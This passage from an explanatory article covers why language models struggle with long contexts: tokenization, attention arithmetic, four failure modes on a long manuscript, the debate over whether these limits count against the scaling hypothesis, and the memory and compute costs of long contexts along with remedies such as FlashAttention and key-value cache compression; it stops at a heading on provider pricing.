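# Context-length limits in language models: why they are treated as an engineering problem and not as evidence against scaling

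## What is a context window, and what fails when a text outgrows it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its context window is the largest number of tokens (units of text, on average a little shorter than a word) that it can handle in one request, including both input and output. The windows of leading models have grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to about a million in 2026. People still run into the limit, mostly with whole books, large codebases and tasks that go on for days.

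Many researchers and developers attribute the resulting failures to engineering constraints and don't treat them as evidence about whether larger models trained on more data will keep improving. Others think some of the failures are more fundamental. At least four different things can go wrong with a long text, but both groups tend to speak of "context limits" as if they were a single problem.

### Tokens, weights and context

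Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for ordinary English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The ratio is nearly the same in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), which puts the roughly 566,000 words of *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens.

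The ratio of words to tokens varies between models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, changed its tokenizer in 2026. According to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold roughly 750,000 words on the older tokenizer and roughly 555,000 on the newer one. *War and Peace* therefore fits comfortably into a million-token window with the older tokenizer but is slightly too long with the newer one.

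What a model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. The model predicts the next token at each position in a large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text in the current request, which includes the question, any documents that come with it, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", and Google's *Long context* compares it to short-term memory.

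A model can pick up a task from its context alone, an ability called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) demonstrated this with GPT-3 by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, into the window before the question. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, using the same weights each time. Google gave its Gemini model a 500-page grammar of Kalamang (a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers), a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences. Google reports that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

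Language models use their context through attention, the basis of the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, and nearly all large language models still follow it. To choose the next token after "Sonya hid the letter under her pillow, and in the morning she could not find the", a model compares the last position with every earlier token and gives each a weight. "Letter" and "hid" should get a lot of weight, and "under" very little. The model then draws information from the tokens in proportion to their weights, which makes "letter" a likely continuation. Real models repeat the comparison many times. *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, estimates that GPT-3 does so 9,216 times for each pair of tokens. Long texts take a lot of computation because the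 model has to compare each new token with all the tokens before it.

A model can attend only to text in its context window, so a sentence outside the window has no influence on the next token, however important it is to the question. Belcak and colleagues attribute the window's limit partly to the model, whose design and training suit it to texts up to some length, and partly to the provider, which may serve the model with a smaller window than it could handle.

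### What the scaling paradigm claims

The scaling paradigm is the approach of improving models mainly by adding parameters (also called weights), data and computation to general training methods. It is based on a measured regularity and an inference from it.

Kaplan and colleagues established the regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured test loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token of text that it did not meet in training. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation grows, provided that the other factors do not hold the model back. A common way to write such a law is

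L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where C is the quantity that grows (computation, say), L∞ is a floor below which loss does not fall, a is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. The exponent α is usually small. With α at 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about a million times the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, because slopes differ between experiments and nobody has tested the curve outside a finite range.

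The inference is that models become more capable as their loss falls. Users care about whether a model can translate, write code or follow an argument, not about loss itself. GPT-3 gave the inference its first strong support. Across 42 benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size, and rose faster when the context included worked examples. They also found that GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks even with examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the writer Gwern drew the bolder conclusion that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. That goes well beyond what a loss curve can establish. Gwern also asks how anyone could predict which abilities will emerge and when, but has no answer.

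The scaling laws predict a model's performance from its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used, but not from the length of its context window. A model can therefore, in principle, perform exactly as the laws predict and still be unable to fit a long book in its context window.

### Four failures with one manuscript

*War and Peace* is a poor test because a model was almost certainly trained on the novel and can answer many questions about it from its weights. Suppose instead that a novelist wants a model's help with an unpublished manuscript of the same length, 566,000 words or about 753,000 tokens.

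Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the manuscript is nearly four times that length. What happens next depends on the novelist's software. If her program sends the whole text straight to Anthropic's servers, it gets the error "prompt is too long" instead of an answer. Chat applications can handle the overflow less visibly, by dropping the oldest text to make room for the newest. If she pastes in the book chapter by chapter, the conversation continues as normal, but the early chapters are dropped. If she then asks about the opening scene, she gets an apology or a guess. Early ChatGPT users often had this problem. According to Understanding AI, ChatGPT's first window was 8,192 tokens, and it would "forget" the beginning of anything longer than about 15 pages.

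Code can also outgrow a context window. Google estimates that a million tokens hold about 50,000 lines of code, so a 200,000-line codebase is about four times too long for even a million-token window.

**Output cut off by a token limit.** The novelist now moves to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window and the older tokenizer, so the whole manuscript fits. She asks for a copy-edited version of the entire book. The model can write at most 128,000 tokens in an ordinary request, so the text breaks off about a sixth of the way through, possibly mid-sentence. When she tells it to go on, the context already holds the manuscript and the first instalment, about 881,000 tokens together. The second instalment stops after about 119,000 more because the window is full.

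The two stops have different causes, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for each. A developer can use the codes to warn the reader or to request a continuation. If the application does neither, the novelist sees only that the edit stops, and she may well conclude that the model gave up.

Hidden reasoning can make this worse. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both count those tokens towards the window. A diagram in Anthropic's documentation shows a turn in which the reasoning uses up the remaining room and no answer follows. To a user unaware of token limits, the model appears unable to solve the problem.

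**Degradation within the window.** A model can miss information even when the whole text fits in its context window and its reply isn't cut off. The novelist asks which of her characters knew about the forged will before the trial. The answer depends on remarks in five chapters, hundreds of pages apart. The model replies promptly and fluently but leaves out two of the characters. When she sends only those five chapters with the same question, it names them all. No error message or stop code marks the first answer as incomplete, so she can discover the problem only if she already knows her book or repeats the question with less text.

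Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot". Google claims up to about 99 percent accuracy when a model has to find one fact in a long text, but says accuracy is lower when there are several to find. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on excerpts from novels, ranging from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and found that accuracy dropped on the longer ones. *SagaScale* (2026), which uses complete novels, reports that most of the 12 models it tested struggled, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception.

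Overlooking passages may be only part of why models do worse on long texts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell with length even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the text contained nothing distracting. The experiments covered only five models and four tasks, so it is unclear how far the finding extends.

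**Loss of what the model learned in a session.** Over a week in one conversation, a novelist explains that two of her characters are the same man under different names, that the odd spellings in the letters are deliberate, and that she dislikes semicolons. By Friday the model's suggestions are much better than on Monday. The following week she opens a new conversation, and the model "corrects" the spellings in the letters. Its general ability hasn't changed, but it no longer has any of the details she taught it.

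This is because her explanations were only in the context, and the weights are the same on the second Monday as on the first. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Even within one conversation, the model has the earlier turns only because software sends them again with each new message. Understanding AI complained in 2024 that people will not want a system that starts "with a clean slate" after each large job, when a human worker would have gained experience from it.

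The loss is less complete than it was, because an application can store the old conversation, or the model can write notes to a file and read them next time. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to such a file improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's figure for one game, but it suggests that newer models make better use of saved notes. The notes affect the model only when they are back in its context, where they take up room like any other text. If the novelist's notes and old conversations keep growing, they will eventually overflow the window too.

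The engineering argument clearly applies to overflow and cut-off output. When the manuscript does not fit, the model cannot read it, so the failure does not test its understanding. When the copy-edit stops at a token limit, the finished part is no worse for it. More room or a further request solves both problems. Whether the argument also applies to degradation within the window is disputed, because the model had the text and still answered worse than it did with less. Gupta and colleagues take their results to show that scale alone does not guarantee robust reasoning, though the exception in *SagaScale* leaves open that better training could remove much of the problem. The loss at the end of a session is also disputed. A larger window delays it and saved notes reduce it, but neither changes the weights, and people disagree about whether a model can learn from experience without such a change.

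## Why are context limits said not to count against scaling?

People were already distinguishing context limits from other failures in 2020. Gwern tested GPT-3 that June, when its context window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The model could not write anything long because the opening no longer fit in the window by the time it neared the end. The window also restricted in-context learning, since the examples and the answer had to share it. Gwern labelled the context limit "fixable", but he labelled GPT-3's tendency to fall into repetitive loops a mystery.

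His rule of thumb was that most of GPT-3's errors came from a context window that was too short, a poor prompt, the way the tokenizer splits words, or unlucky random choices of the next token. He ruled these out before considering that language models might never manage the task.

### An early scare about the scaling curve

That summer the context window also came up in a debate about whether scaling was about to stop. In July 2020 the London machine-learning researcher Andy Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on the forum LessWrong, arguing that large companies could already afford models far bigger than GPT-3. One possible obstacle was that the scaling laws found by Kaplan and colleagues would break down, which they had forecast would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation. (A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations a second.) GPT-3 had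 taken about 3,640, so the predicted breakdown seemed less than a factor of three away.

The forecast came from two curves, one predicting loss from the amount of computation and the other from the amount of text. They could not both continue, because at a large enough scale the first predicted a lower loss than the second allowed. Jones noted that Kaplan and colleagues had worked with sequences of 1,024 tokens, and asked in the comments whether the barrier came from the information content of language itself or only from that of 1,024-token strings. He leaned towards the strings, but was uneasy that nobody else had raised the point, including Kaplan and colleagues.

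One reply cited an appendix to the scaling-laws paper. With equal parameter counts, a model with an 8-token window predicted the first 8 tokens of a text better than a model with a 1,024-token window, and later tokens took more parameters to predict equally well. Window length therefore affected the curves, although the laws treated its effect as roughly zero. Another commenter thought that a longer window gives a model more to learn, and that GPT-3's move to 2,048 tokens had therefore probably postponed the breakdown. Gwern left room for the same possibility in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he wondered what a further fall in loss might bring, perhaps helped by wider windows.

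The trend did not stop at 10,000 petaflop/s-days. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts GPT-4 at about a hundred times the scale of GPT-3 and cites OpenAI's report that it could predict GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. This doesn't show that Jones had found the right explanation, because developers had since changed how they divided computation between parameters and data. The 2020 forecast assumed that most extra computation would go to parameters, but under the later rule that Patel describes, about half goes to extra data. It was therefore reasonable to suspect the context window in 2020, but nobody in that discussion had tested its effect separately.

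### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now heads Anthropic, has made the best-known recent statement of the engineering view. He drew the distinction behind it in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). Patel asked how he would explain a stall in scaling before models reached human-level intelligence. Amodei said he would separate a problem with the fundamental theory from a practical issue, such as running out of data or computation. Another possibility was that the architecture was wrong. Older recurrent networks, for instance, cannot attend to the distant past as transformers can, so their scaling curve would have a different slope. If none of this explained the stall, he would blame the training objective, because predicting the next word might give too much weight to common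 tokens and too little to the rare ones that matter for, say, expert programming.

Patel raised context windows in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but had stayed in roughly the same range for the two years since. Users also reported that models got worse on much longer inputs, so he asked why anyone should expect windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens.

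"This isn't a research problem," Amodei replied. "This is an engineering and inference problem." Inference here means running a trained model for its users. His main reason was that a provider serving long contexts has to hold the key-value cache, the stored results for every token read so far, in its processors' memory. He attributed the degradation to models receiving longer inputs than they had trained on.

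Amodei has presumably seen measurements that outsiders have not, but he cited none, and he said he no longer follows the details of how the memory works. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, because Anthropic sells access to these models and does better if customers and investors believe the remaining faults are a matter of engineering. By his account, the company's revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This interest is no reason to think he is wrong, but the claim needs support from people who do not sell the models.

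### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Gwern nor Amodei sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction is:

1. No reader can use text that nobody has shown it.
2. The designer's budget sets the size of the window, and what the model has learned does not.
3. The failure disappears when the same text fits.
4. A longer window leaves the method of learning unchanged.

It follows that failures caused by the window give no reason to doubt that more parameters, data and computation will keep improving models.

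This is a claim about evidence, so it can be put in terms of probability. Let S be the claim that scaling keeps working and F a failure that someone observes. F changes the odds on S by the factor

P(F | S) / P(F | not S)

If a novelist sends a 753,000-token manuscript to a model with a 200,000-token window, the model will fail whether or not the scaling hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the failure doesn't change the odds that the hypothesis is true. Fixing the overflow isn't evidence for scaling either, because it only makes it possible to test the model on the manuscript.

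**No reader can use text it hasn't been shown.** Nobody disputes this for a single request, but the novelist who pasted in her book chapter by chapter did show the model the opening scene, and the model kept nothing of it. A human editor who read chapter one in January would still remember some of it in March. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum essay that collects the sceptics' case, objects that language models cannot commit new knowledge to long-term memory after training. The premise is a fair defence of the model's wrong answer about the opening scene, but not of a design in which reading leaves no lasting trace.

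**The designer's budget sets the hard limit on the window.** In a Hacker News discussion, someone doubted that any language model would have a window large enough for a role-playing story that runs over several sessions. Gwern answered that a developer could train the model further on the story instead, and warned against mistaking "specific engineering choices" for limits of the technology. A user in the same thread, who had used Gemini for translation, put its usable window at about 150,000 tokens, against an advertised 2 million. This is one person's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, Google's budget explains the advertised limit but not the shorter usable length. On Amodei's account, the usable length comes from training, so it depends on what the model has learned.

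The defense that a longer context window "only costs money" also has limits. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes a program that stores its training text in a table and predicts the next word by looking up the most common continuation. With enough text and storage, it would reach any level of accuracy that prediction allows, yet nobody thinks it is a practical route to general intelligence. The scaling claim is only interesting if practical amounts of data and computation are enough. Likewise, a context window that someone could build only at an absurd price does not help the argument for scaling.

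**The failure disappears when the same text fits.** Experiments can refute this premise, and have done so for some failures. A large enough window prevents overflow by definition, but *NovelHopQA* and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* both found that models did worse on longer texts even when those texts fit. People who apply the engineering argument to every failure on a long text are assuming this premise when they need to show it.

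**A longer window leaves the method of learning unchanged.** Amodei's recipe is to train on longer texts and then find a way to serve them. The model still learns by predicting tokens and adjusting its weights. Patel objected that with longer training texts, the same computation covers fewer of them. A million tokens of training can be a thousand texts of a thousand tokens each, or a single text of a million. He moved on before Amodei could answer. Longer texts therefore mean less variety for the same computation, but the claim that the method is unchanged can still be true. This claim would be less secure if long windows turned out to need a different kind of attention, because the architecture would change even though the objective stayed the same.

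### Failures that critics do count

The failures that sceptics cite against scaling mostly involve short texts. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* observes that GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a small maze described in words, even though the whole maze fitted easily in its context window. The essay takes this contrast as evidence that GPT-3 had memorised many chess positions and had not learned to search through possible moves in general. It also describes a basic neural network that learns to copy its input but trains only on odd numbers, and so does not reliably copy even ones. More room for input would not help that network, since each number already fits.

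Patel's *Will scaling work?* is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic's main complaint is that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need too much data to learn something. The sceptic says models train on as much text as a person would take in over 20,000 years, yet their reasoning is still mediocre. A child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently at once, but a model has to meet the idea many times in many settings. The sceptic also says models generalise weakly, since a model can know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still not know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. That question is only about ten words long, so a context limit doesn't explain the failure.

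The believer replies that models learn a remarkable amount, given that most of their training text is irrelevant junk and that predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want done. Humans also start with a genome that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Patel himself saw a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right. The essay and the debate both concern models that newer ones replaced long ago, so they are more useful for illustrating what would count against scaling than for describing present models.

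Amodei accepts part of this complaint. In the 2026 interview he told Patel that there is "an actual sample efficiency difference", because models train on trillions of tokens and people never see trillions of words. He called this a puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He suggested that training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that a trained model with a million tokens of context learns and adapts very well within it.

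This reply makes the context window harder to set aside, because if in-context learning makes up for slow learning in training, the case for scaling depends partly on how well models learn from long inputs. A defender of scaling can't use long contexts to answer the complaint about sample efficiency and also treat every long-context failure as irrelevant.

### Is it an excuse?

A sceptic can object that the engineering argument protects scaling from refutation. When a model fails, someone blames the window. If the text fitted in the window, they blame the length of the training texts, and if that was adequate, they blame something else. In the Hacker News thread, for example, after the complaint about Gemini, another commenter blamed the samplers (the procedures that choose each token from the model's probabilities) and predicted that providers would have found better ones by late 2027. The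 prediction can be checked because it has a date, but the commenter gave no reason to think that samplers were at fault.

Patel made a similar complaint about a different explanation, telling Amodei that it is "cope" to say models have failed to take over office work because the technology needs time to diffuse through the economy. He argued that hiring a person is more trouble and riskier than copying a model that has already proved itself, yet companies hire people constantly. Amodei answered that diffusion is real, because large companies have to satisfy lawyers, pass security reviews and persuade thousands of staff to use the technology. He added that he does not claim today's models are already generally intelligent.

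No editor can hold 566,000 words in mind at once, but editors still edit long novels by taking notes, rereading, and remembering the book better as they go. A limited context therefore cannot be the only reason a model fails at this job. The model must also lack some of the ways people cope with this limit, or use them badly.

Still, people often have good reasons to set failures aside. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees on a cold day is no evidence against meteorology if it has been lying in the sun. An explanation for a failure is credible when it predicts where such failures will occur, can be tested separately from the failure it was meant to explain, and points to a remedy that works.

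Overflow easily meets this standard. A developer can count tokens in advance to see which manuscripts will not fit. She can also paste the missing passage back into the conversation, without changing the model, and see whether the answer improves. Longer windows do fix the problem, since texts that were far too long for GPT-3 fit in today's windows. It is harder to show that degradation within the window meets the standard. If training length is the cause, a model trained on longer texts should stop degrading at those lengths, and that prediction has to be tested.

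Gwern's explanation of why GPT-3 rhymed badly is a good comparison because it is also an engineering explanation, and its record is mixed. GPT-3 read tokens, not letters, so two words that rhyme might have no token in common. OpenAI used tokens to fit more text into the context window, since a text can take up as little as a third as much space in tokens as in single characters. Gwern reasoned that the tokens hid spelling and sound from the model. GPT-3 should therefore have had trouble with rhymes, puns, anagrams and arithmetic but not with satire or parody, and its failures followed this pattern.

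The explanation could also be tested separately, because a user can change how a text divides into tokens without changing the model. Results on anagrams improved when users put spaces between the letters. Arithmetic improved several-fold when they wrote large numbers with commas, which one tester confirmed over thousands of examples. For rhyme, Gwern tried spacing out the letters and adding phonetic spellings, but neither brought a breakthrough. He concluded that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and that scaling would bring only minor gains. Later chat models write rhyming verse readily even though they still read tokens, so he seems to have overestimated the obstacle. The tests support the explanation for anagrams and arithmetic but leave it doubtful for rhyme.

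Gwern did not explain away every failure, either. He gave GPT-3 examples of a parity task, which asks whether a string of digits contains an even or an odd number of ones. However many examples he added, the model put almost exactly equal probability on the two answers, and he reported no sign of learning. In the 2023 interview, Amodei also told Patel that he would look for a fundamental fault if a much bigger model were no better than its predecessor after researchers had tried every architecture. Both men therefore allow that scaling could fail, but Amodei's condition is very hard to meet because researchers can always think of another architecture. Whether it is fair to keep trying new ones depends on what was originally claimed about scaling.

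### What "the paradigm" includes

On a narrow reading, the scaling paradigm is the same transformer with more computation. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* mentions this version, "literally just scaling up transformers", but argues against a looser one that allows a somewhat different architecture and perhaps an extra component. The strong scaling hypothesis in Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is similarly loose. It applies once someone has found an architecture that scales, and Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense.

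Amodei's version is broader still. He traces it to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot. These are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items that keep the numbers stable during training. The list, as he recounted it to Patel, does not include the transformer or the context window.

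Overflow does not count against the paradigm on either reading, as long as the longer window is affordable. The readings differ on everything else. If a model still does worse on long inputs after its developer has trained it on texts of that length, this counts against the paradigm on the narrow reading, because more training of the same kind has not helped. On the broad reading, it is a reason to try another form of attention. Similarly, a model may be able to finish a month's work only with a harness, the software around a model that decides what enters its context and what tools it can call. On the narrow reading, the need for a harness shows that the larger transformer was not enough by itself, but the broad reading includes harnesses.

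The broad reading describes current practice better, since most companies now build systems of that kind, but it rules out very little. A commenter on *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* objected that ChatGPT already went beyond scaling, because its improvement over GPT-3 came from carefully chosen training data and not from a much larger model. The author replied that such systems were still mostly big transformers with comparatively minor additions, and the commenter answered that those additions had brought huge gains. Both had a point, which suggests that the size of an addition doesn't reliably show whether it belongs to the scaling paradigm. The author then offered a better criterion, which was whether general intelligence still requires new theoretical breakthroughs.

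Gwern's contrast between the strong and weak scaling hypotheses makes that criterion more concrete. In 2020 he attributed the weak version to DeepMind. It holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms one by one, for exploration, long-term memory and so on, and that each will scale once it exists. If long windows, ordinary training and saved notes prove sufficient for long work, then context limits were an engineering problem and don't count against the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis will have been closer to the truth if lasting memory needs an algorithm that nobody has yet invented, even if that algorithm also improves with scale.

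## What does a longer context cost in computation and memory?

Amodei's claim that long contexts are "an engineering and inference problem" is partly about how much computation and memory they take. Anyone who knows a model's dimensions can estimate both.

### Attention step by step

A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer in a stack (96 in GPT-3) updates these lists in turn. In the attention part of a layer, as Vaswani and colleagues describe it, the model multiplies each token's list by trained weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at the token's position, the key encodes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself.

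Take the last word of "Sonya hid the letter under her pillow, and in the morning she could not find the". The model multiplies that word's query by the key of each token up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, since very large scores would probably slow down training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If "letter" scored 4, "hid" 3 and "under" 0, and there were no other tokens, the weights would be about 72, 27 and 1 percent. Finally, the model adds up the values in those proportions. For a whole text at once, the formula is

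Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of a key. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that they get no weight.

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. GPT-3 divides its width of 12,288 among 96 heads per layer, so each head has keys of 128 numbers. Because the heads share the width, together they take about as much computation as one full-width head would.

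### How the computation grows

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the operations. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn operations, because each step involves a multiplication and an addition. For a text of n tokens, one layer of standard design needs:

- 6nd² to compute the queries, keys and values
- 2n²d to compute the scores
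- 2n²d to add up the weighted values
- 2nd² to combine the results of the heads
- 16nd² for the feed-forward network, which expands each token's list to 4d numbers and shrinks it again

The total is 24nd² + 4n²d, or 24nd²(1 + n/(6d)). *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) gives the same formula. The first term, for the weight matrices, grows in proportion to the length of the text, n, while the second, for attention, grows with its square. The two terms are equal when n = 6d.

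In GPT-3, the quadratic part of attention would take as much computation as the rest of the layers at a context of 73,728 tokens. The model's window in 2020 held only 2,048, so the quadratic part took about 2.7 percent of the operations in its layers, and doubling the window would have raised the computation per token by less than 3 percent. The quadratic part mattered even less in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues were translating single sentences, which usually had fewer tokens than the model's vectors had dimensions.

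At a million tokens, attention in a model of GPT-3's shape would take about 13.6 times as many operations as the weight matrices, or 93 percent of the total. The text would be 488 times as long as GPT-3's window, but processing it would take about 6,900 times as many operations as processing a full window. Software that skips the masked attention scores halves the attention work. This lowers the increase from 6,900 times to about 3,700 times, and raises the length at which attention takes as many operations as the weight matrices to 147,456 tokens.

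These figures depend on the model's shape. Doubling the width quadruples the work with the weight matrices but only doubles the attention work, so attention takes a smaller share of the computation in a wider model at any given length. Scaling up a model's width therefore reduces the proportional increase in computation from a longer context. Many recent models, however, use only some of their weights for each token, which makes attention's share larger.

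Training multiplies both parts of the formula by the same factor, three or four depending on how the developer saves memory. This strengthens Patel's objection that the same amount of computation covers fewer long texts than short ones. In a model shaped like GPT-3, one text of a million tokens would take between 8 and 14 times as much computation as a thousand texts of a thousand tokens each.

### How the memory grows

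A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Those keys and values never change, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. The software therefore stores them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again. For each token, the cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. That comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A full window of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB. A million tokens, which is more than the model accepts, would take 328 GB, over twice as much as the model's weights.

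All the users on a machine can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. A server with eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips has roughly 500 GB of memory left after loading Llama's weights (about 141 GB). That is enough for about 150 conversations of 10,000 tokens, 11 with full windows, or one of a million tokens. The chips must also reread a conversation's whole cache for every token they write. This supports Amodei's account of why long contexts are expensive to serve.

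### Remedies that keep full attention

Developers can avoid much of this cost and still let every token attend to all the earlier ones. (Cheaper forms of attention, which skip or compress some of the comparisons, are a different matter.)

**FlashAttention** computes attention without storing the full table of scores. Standard attention stores an n × n table, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains. At 2 bytes per score, the table takes about 8 MB per head at 2,048 tokens, 34 GB at 131,072 and 2 TB at a million. The method introduced in *FlashAttention* (2022) loads the keys and values in blocks into a small, fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for a block, adds the weighted values to a running result and discards the scores. Softmax needs the total over all tokens, so the program keeps a running total and rescales the earlier results as new blocks arrive.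 Apart from rounding, the answer is the same as with standard attention.

With FlashAttention, the memory that attention needs while it runs grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. The number of operations stays quadratic, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out, and so does the traffic between the chip's slow and fast memory, though with a much smaller constant. That survey puts the typical speed-up at two to three times. An earlier survey, *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023), cites best cases of 7.6 times the speed and a twentieth of the memory. A million-token text still takes a lot of computation, but FlashAttention removes the need to store a 2 TB table for each head, which no chip could hold.

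**Ring attention** handles texts too long for one chip by dividing them among many chips arranged in a ring. Each chip keeps the queries for its own part of the text and passes its keys and values to the next chip while it computes. After a full circuit, every query has been compared with every key it needs. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) reports context 256 times as long as earlier methods allowed on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, and training sequences of more than 30 million tokens. The experiments kept the total number of tokens in a training batch the same, so each batch held fewer texts when the texts were longer. Ring attention spreads the memory over more chips but does not reduce the number of operations, so "near-infinite" in the title refers only to how much text fits in memory.

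**Grouped-query attention** makes the cache smaller. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads, but every eight share one set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each query head had its own. The model still computes scores for all 64 heads, so attention takes almost as much computation as before. *Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that the method also increases FlashAttention's savings, because the chip has less data to move. However, sharing makes the keys and values less varied, which can reduce the model's quality somewhat.

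**Latent attention**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shrinks the cache further. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, from which the model can derive the keys and values for all its heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, while Llama 3.1 70B stores 2,048 in each of its 80. DeepSeek-V3's cache is therefore about a fifth of the size, but using the compressed lists takes extra computation.

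**Quantised caches** store each number less precisely. The cache shrinks to half its size if each number takes one byte instead of two, and to a quarter if it takes half a byte, apart from a little overhead. The rounding errors can make the model less accurate, so a provider has to test how much precision it can give up.

The table shows what these methods save, assuming 2 bytes per number unless noted. All the figures follow from the formula and the models' dimensions. Figures for lengths beyond a model's context window are hypothetical.

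| Model and cache | Per token | At 131,072 tokens | At a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, separate keys and values for each head | 4.7 MB | 618 GB | 4,719 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, if each query head had its own | 2.6 MB | 344 GB | 2,621 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B as built, with grouped queries | 0.33 MB | 43 GB | 328 GB |
| The same with 1 byte per number | 0.16 MB | 21 GB | 164 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, with latent attention | 0.07 MB | 9 GB | 70 GB |

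DeepSeek-V3's cache uses 67 times less memory per token than GPT-3's, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters. That is good evidence for the engineering view, since better design greatly reduced the memory needed for long contexts and the models still learned by predicting tokens. However, each model's cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

**Paged caches** waste less memory. Simple serving software reserves one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible conversation. With Llama, that would tie up 43 GB for a conversation that needs only 3 GB. PagedAttention, part of the serving program vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, and conversations with the same opening can share blocks. A machine can then serve more users at once, but a conversation that fills the context window still needs as much memory as before.

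**Prompt caching** keeps the key-value cache after a request so that a later request with the same opening can reuse it. The opening has to be identical, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. When the novelist asks another question at the end of her manuscript, the model has to process only the question, but if she changes a word in the first chapter, it has to process nearly the whole manuscript again. Even with caching, tokens in the question and answer still attend to the whole manuscript, and the provider has to store the cache between requests.

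### What providers charge

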